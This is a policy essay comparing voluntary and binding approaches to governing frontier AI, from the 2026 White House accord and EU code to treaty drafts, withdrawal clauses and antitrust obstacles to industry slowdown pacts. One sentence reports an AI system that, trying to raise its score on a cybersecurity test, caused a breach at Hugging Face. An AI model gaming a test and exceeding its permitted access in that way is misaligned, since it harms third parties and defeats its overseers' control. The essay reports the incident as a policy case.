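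American policy has moved between mandatory and voluntary rules with each change of president and sometimes within one presidency. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

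On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promises to adopt strong internal controls, set up a team to monitor them, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee examine the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

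The original text had no penalties or dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

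An outside auditor is more than the Seoul commitments require, and one with access to a company's systems could learn things that a published framework doesn't reveal. But the company chooses and hires the auditor and sets the internal standards. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some signatories had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps, so it may add little to what they were doing.

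Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted the accord and circulated it beforehand. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and something the whole industry could accept (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Meta thus wrote voluntary terms in Washington a year after declining the code in Brussels. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord, so companies do not simply divide into those that accept rules and those that refuse them.

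| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed, framework published | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed, framework published | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed, framework published | Declined | Signed |
| xAI | Signed, framework published | Signed one chapter | Signed, through SpaceX |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | Signed | Not a signatory |
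| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed, no framework | No public position | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Did not sign | No public position | Not a signatory |

Because the three arrangements overlap, a Western company that declines one usually still belongs to another. The largest gap is in China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are subject to Chinese regulation but have accepted none of the three, and the accord does nothing to close that gap. The week before the signing, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but on the day of the signing Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

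Microsoft's and Amazon's refusals have not undone the accord, since the six signatories went on to set dates without them. But the accord is about ten weeks old, and its first deadline is still weeks away. Auditors may find serious faults in 2027, and the accord has no penalty for a company that leaves them uncorrected.

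## Flexible or binding rules for many AI developers

Most existing AI commitments let each company set its own limits, and several leading developers have since loosened theirs. Some people who want stronger international rules would model them on the Paris Agreement, while others want governments to set limits in a treaty and enforce them. Climate negotiators faced the same choice, so Kyoto and Paris provide evidence for both sides, though a party's withdrawal affects the remaining parties differently in AI than in climate.

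### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

*What AI Governance Demands* (Palacio, 2026), an essay by former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, calls for a framework more flexible than a classic treaty. In the full text, which Pearls and Irritations republished as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, she borrows voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation from Paris, and testing and verification from nuclear non-proliferation. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. Paris has no such bodies.

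*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* proposes a similar design for a different reason. It argues that a binding global treaty may be untenable because countries' interests and technical capacities differ so much. Its design combines voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, with separate layers for different domains and technical help for developing countries.

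The argument for such an agreement has four premises:

1. Broad membership matters, because AI risks cross borders.
2. The major powers will not accept binding limits.
3. Pledges tighten over time if others review them.
4. One exit need not end the regime.

Broad membership matters less for an AI agreement than for a climate one. The six largest emitters produce 62% of the world's greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement needs many other countries to deal with the rest. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. If 190 countries joined an agreement without those two, it would restrain hardly any of these companies. Other countries could matter more later, because developers facing limits at home might move their data centres abroad, much as some emissions moved abroad under Kyoto.

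The climate record is strong evidence that major powers refuse binding limits. The United States refused them in the 1991 talks, when it rejected Kyoto, and at Paris, where China and India refused them too. Chatham House, a London policy institute, expects the same for AI. It reasons that the United States has no incentive to tie itself to other countries because it can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and that China has difficulty accepting outside verification. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* adds that the two may be less willing to limit AI than emissions, because each fears giving the other an advantage.

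Governments have accepted binding limits on weapons, however. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that they did so because they strongly believed nuclear war was a danger, and that this belief led many states to accept international inspectors at their nuclear sites. A government that believes one of its own companies could lose control of a dangerous AI system has a much more direct reason to act than a country that cuts its emissions, which receives only a small share of the benefit. Governments may therefore refuse binding rules on AI only as long as they consider the danger remote. Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis.

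The claim that reviewed pledges tighten over time has the weakest support. Countries did strengthen their climate pledges after 2020, but the next round barely changed the outlook, and cheap solar power probably helped as much as review did. Safeguards on AI models have not become cheaper in the same way. Four leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Those promises were not formally reviewed, so they are not a fair test of a Paris-like agreement, but review under Paris did not prevent Canada and New Zealand from weakening their climate policies.

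The best evidence from Paris that an agreement can outlast a major power's exit is that the United States has left twice and no other country has followed. But the remaining countries had mostly pledged what they were willing to do anyway, so they lost little by carrying on. An AI agreement would be equally durable only if the remaining developers also lost little by carrying on after a rival left.

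### The case for binding limits

Voluntary pledges are least reliable when a developer would lose its competitive position by keeping them, so supporters of binding limits want governments to impose the same rule on everyone. Some developers now make a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His follow-up essay proposed principles for legislation. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

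The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has gone much further and drafted a treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

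Members would enforce the limits by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. It authorises sanctions against violators, including countries outside the agreement, and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres.

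Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder treaty that stops development only under certain conditions. Government AI safety institutes would examine each model above a computation threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used.

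The United States avoided Kyoto's binding targets by refusing to ratify, Canada withdrew shortly before it would have missed its target, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but declined new targets. The draft by Scher and colleagues is written to prevent an exit like Canada's. A country that leaves must give a year's notice, cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The remaining members may still use force afterwards to stop it from building a dangerous system. The draft also has no end date, so there is no second period for which a member could decline a new target, as Japan did.

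The proposal depends on both the United States and China, but the United States could still stay out, and no clause can bind a country that never joins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Enforcement would also be weakest against the two founders. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, and the draft lets a member act alone on credible evidence, but neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons.

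The conditional treaty is easier to join because it requires no pause until an audit finds an unacceptable risk. This delay creates the same problem Kyoto had with Canada, which left once its target became expensive to meet. A government would have the most reason to leave the AI treaty when an institute ordered its leading company to pause, and that might well be the company whose model worried everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues list no terms for withdrawal.

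AI treaties would have one means of enforcement that climate treaties lack, because a few companies make most advanced chips and exporters can withhold them from a single country. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a proposal for countries to trade AI products only with those that meet common standards, and research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. These measures could persuade countries that need foreign chips and markets to join, but they would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.

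Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, which compares the AI summits with the climate COPs, argues that the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol essentially defeated its aim of capping emissions. This overstates the effect, because the other large industrialised emitters ratified anyway. An AI treaty might collapse if a major power left, however, because the remaining developers can lose their lead to a rival that leaves.

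### What a rival's exit costs those who stay

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, a European steelworks that was cutting its emissions may have faced slightly tougher American competition, but its cuts cost no more and were no less effective than before. But an AI developer that keeps a time-consuming safeguard after its rival has dropped one can lose its competitive position entirely.

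Suppose two developers are working on equally powerful models. The leader could release its model today and the follower in three months. A safeguard, such as a thorough outside test followed by repairs, would take either of them four months.

| Who adopts the safeguard | Leader releases | Follower releases | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Today | Month 3 | Leader, by 3 months |
| Both | Month 4 | Month 7 | Leader, by 3 months |
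| Only the leader | Month 4 | Month 3 | Follower, by 1 month |
| Only the follower | Today | Month 7 | Leader, by 7 months |

If both developers adopt the safeguard, the leader stays ahead and both models are safer. But each developer gains four months on the other by skipping it, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this dilemma. If both had promised to adopt the safeguard and the follower then withdrew, the leader would have a strong reason to withdraw too.

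A country with a large lead can take some precautions without an agreement, but in a close race it can take hardly any. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. With that lead, the United States could adopt the four-month safeguard alone and remain three months ahead, but a second safeguard of the same length would put it a month behind. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

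The example assumes that being first is very valuable and that the safeguard only delays the developer using it, but neither is always true. Customers may prefer the safer model, and an accident can be expensive. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its training after an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test led to a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the pause, so a leading developer can stop for a while without a promise from its rivals.

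If both developers are American, a single US law can require both to adopt the safeguard, and neither gains by objecting to an international agreement. If one is American and the other Chinese, no government can impose the rule on both, so the dilemma becomes one between states.

### Few developers, rapid change and no equivalent of a tonne

The small number of frontier AI developers makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But a small group depends more on each member. In Harstad's model of climate pledges, losing one of three countries halves what the remaining two pledge, whereas the loss of one country in 195 barely affects the others.

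A five-year cycle like that of the NDCs would be far too slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a developer would need only 1/243 as much. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, less than half the level at which their draft begins any monitoring. The decline is uneven, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of it by itself.

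This explains why the draft restricts research as well as computation, and lets a technical body adjust the thresholds between review conferences held every three years. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues describe would review the threshold once a year or every couple of months. With such frequent changes, a government that joined an AI treaty would be accepting limits it had not yet seen. Paris avoids this difficulty because a country can keep one climate target for five years.

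AI is also harder to measure than emissions. Countries report emissions in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computation used in training, which authorities can track because it requires large numbers of specialised chips. But this doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting system is. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for regulation varies from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

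Testing the models directly avoids some of this problem but creates others. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. The British AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a high score is also ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help. Without such tests, a company told to pause could dispute the finding, much as governments dispute their fair share of emission cuts.

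A single failure can also do much more harm in AI than in climate policy. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and a 5% chance without them.

| Developers keeping their safeguards | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten | 1% |
| Nine | 6% |
| None | 40% |

If one of ten AI developers drops its safeguards, the risk rises about sixfold. By comparison, if one of ten equal emitters stopped cutting its emissions, the world would lose only a tenth of the cuts. The nine remaining developers still prevent most of the danger by keeping their safeguards, so a major exit is worrying but doesn't justify the others giving up.

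These percentages are invented, and disagreement about the real ones explains much of the disagreement about treaties. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and argue that governments would not tolerate that risk from a nuclear plant. Harvard International Review notes that others consider these fears exaggerated and think regulation may do more harm, partly by holding back new companies. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled model would cause limited, repairable damage can reasonably accept a flexible agreement that most developers keep, but such an agreement may not be enough if one uncontrolled model could kill everyone.

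### How easy it should be to leave

Finke surveyed eight treaties and regimes on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole agreement should lapse. They mainly set out how a single country could leave. Several of the clauses appear here:

| Agreement | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years, after a fixed initial period | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty for everyone |
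| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of violations |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | The United States and Russia later replaced it |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after 3 years as a party | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year | Nobody has left, and no nuclear power has joined |

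Many arms treaties also require a departing country to cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. This requirement has not stopped determined governments from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty prevented it from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

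Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the cap after the outsider had caught up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

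The figure depends on these assumptions. Faster construction would call for a shorter period, and reliable monitoring of chips in other countries would allow a longer one because it would give members earlier warning. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

Finke's four months and the one year that Scher and colleagues propose address different dangers. Finke wants members to be able to respond to an outsider, while Scher and colleagues fear the departing member and want time to remove its chips. The Paris record is discouraging for the longer period, because the United States was legally bound for a year after its second notice but largely stopped taking part immediately. A government that had decided to race for more powerful AI would be unlikely to spend its last year in the agreement dismantling its data centres.

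Notice is more useful as a warning to the other parties. If the United States gave four months' notice, China could give its own the next day, and both would be free of the agreement at almost the same time. This removes most of the advantage of leaving first, which may deter some exits. But one major power's exit would probably end the agreement, as Japan's notice ended the naval treaty. No party to the Paris Agreement had a comparable reason to match the American withdrawal.

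Finke also proposes ending the agreement after five years unless its members agree on conditions for raising the cap or extend the agreement by two years. A new organisation would propose those conditions in that time. A fixed term makes joining less daunting, but it also lets every member decline to continue when the term ends, as several countries did after Kyoto's first period. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the cap to lapse could use the five years to prepare for a rapid expansion.

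### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Developers in the two-company example could solve their problem with a contract, but competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to slow AI development therefore risk a lawsuit, while governments can make the same agreement without violating the Act.

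Four consumers filed an antitrust suit in California on 18 September 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements, contains no leaked documents, and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are false. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance.

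Companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspects them of trying to protect their position against newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown agreement could also save the leading companies a great deal of money and keep their prices high.

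Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, such as a letter stating whether the government would challenge a particular plan. One warned that courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Another preferred regulation in advance to any agreement between companies. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

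A company runs little antitrust risk by publishing its own safety limits, because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk is much larger when two companies promise each other to delay their models. Antitrust law therefore encourages separate pledges like those made under the Paris Agreement, which are the arrangement most likely to fail when a rival defects. This is a strong reason for governments to be the ones who set any rule that slows development, even if companies are willing to set it themselves.

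### Mixed designs

A framework convention would start with general duties that most governments could accept and leave detailed limits to later protocols. The UNFCCC works this way, with Kyoto as a protocol to it. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention for AI could prevent a split between a treaty led by the United States and another led by China. It would also let governments postpone rules on questions that scientists cannot yet answer. This design would solve much of the participation problem, but not delay or vagueness. Kyoto came into force 11 years after the UNFCCC and Paris 22 years after it, which would be far too slow for AI. Such delays are not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol came into force within four months of its parent convention.

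Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend starting with some precise duties where governments already agree and a list of protocols to negotiate by fixed dates. They would also make market access depend on compliance. Even a modest convention can take time to attract members. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. By March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but it was not yet binding, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). Villalobos and Maas also criticise its exceptions for private companies and national security.

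Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, so a country that leaves the convention loses its place in those protocols too. The American exit from the UNFCCC has therefore made it harder for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement. An AI convention could reduce the damage from a major power's exit by letting non-parties join individual protocols, such as one on reporting accidents.

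Governments could also combine binding reporting with limits that each country or company sets for itself, much as Paris does for emissions. Companies would have a legal duty to report incidents, admit outside evaluators and publish their safety limits, but would choose those limits. Major powers might accept such a system because it demands little of them, and it would raise few antitrust concerns because it requires no agreement between competitors. It would let everyone see whether a rival had adopted a safeguard, but would not require the rival to adopt one. In the two-developer example, the leader would learn sooner that it was about to fall behind, and might therefore drop its own safeguard sooner.

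Reporting to an international body would also end when a country left, as American reporting under the UNFCCC has. Domestic law offers some protection against this. California, for example, could keep requiring reports from its developers after a federal withdrawal, unless Congress overrode it.

Developers can address the fear of being overtaken directly by making commitments that apply only if their rivals join. Suppose the leader in the example promises to adopt the four-month safeguard only if the follower does. If the follower refuses, the leader skips the safeguard too. The follower therefore releases its model three months after the leader whether it accepts or refuses. Refusing no longer gains it anything, so even a slight preference for safety is enough to make it accept.

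This works only if the leader can see what the follower is doing. A follower that secretly skipped the safeguard would finish a month ahead, so conditional commitments need the inspections that governments find hardest to accept. They also need the right developers to join. If a third developer five months behind the leader stayed out, it would release its model before the follower, giving the follower a reason to refuse. The third developer could demand concessions for joining, as Russia did when Kyoto could not take effect without it.

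Conditional promises between companies also resemble the offer and acceptance alleged in the California lawsuit. Governments could avoid this by writing the condition into law, so that an American limit took effect only when China adopted an equivalent one and inspectors confirmed it. Neither country would have to move first. But if either repealed its law, the other's limit would lapse too, unless both governments had agreed on a minimum set of safeguards that stayed in force regardless.
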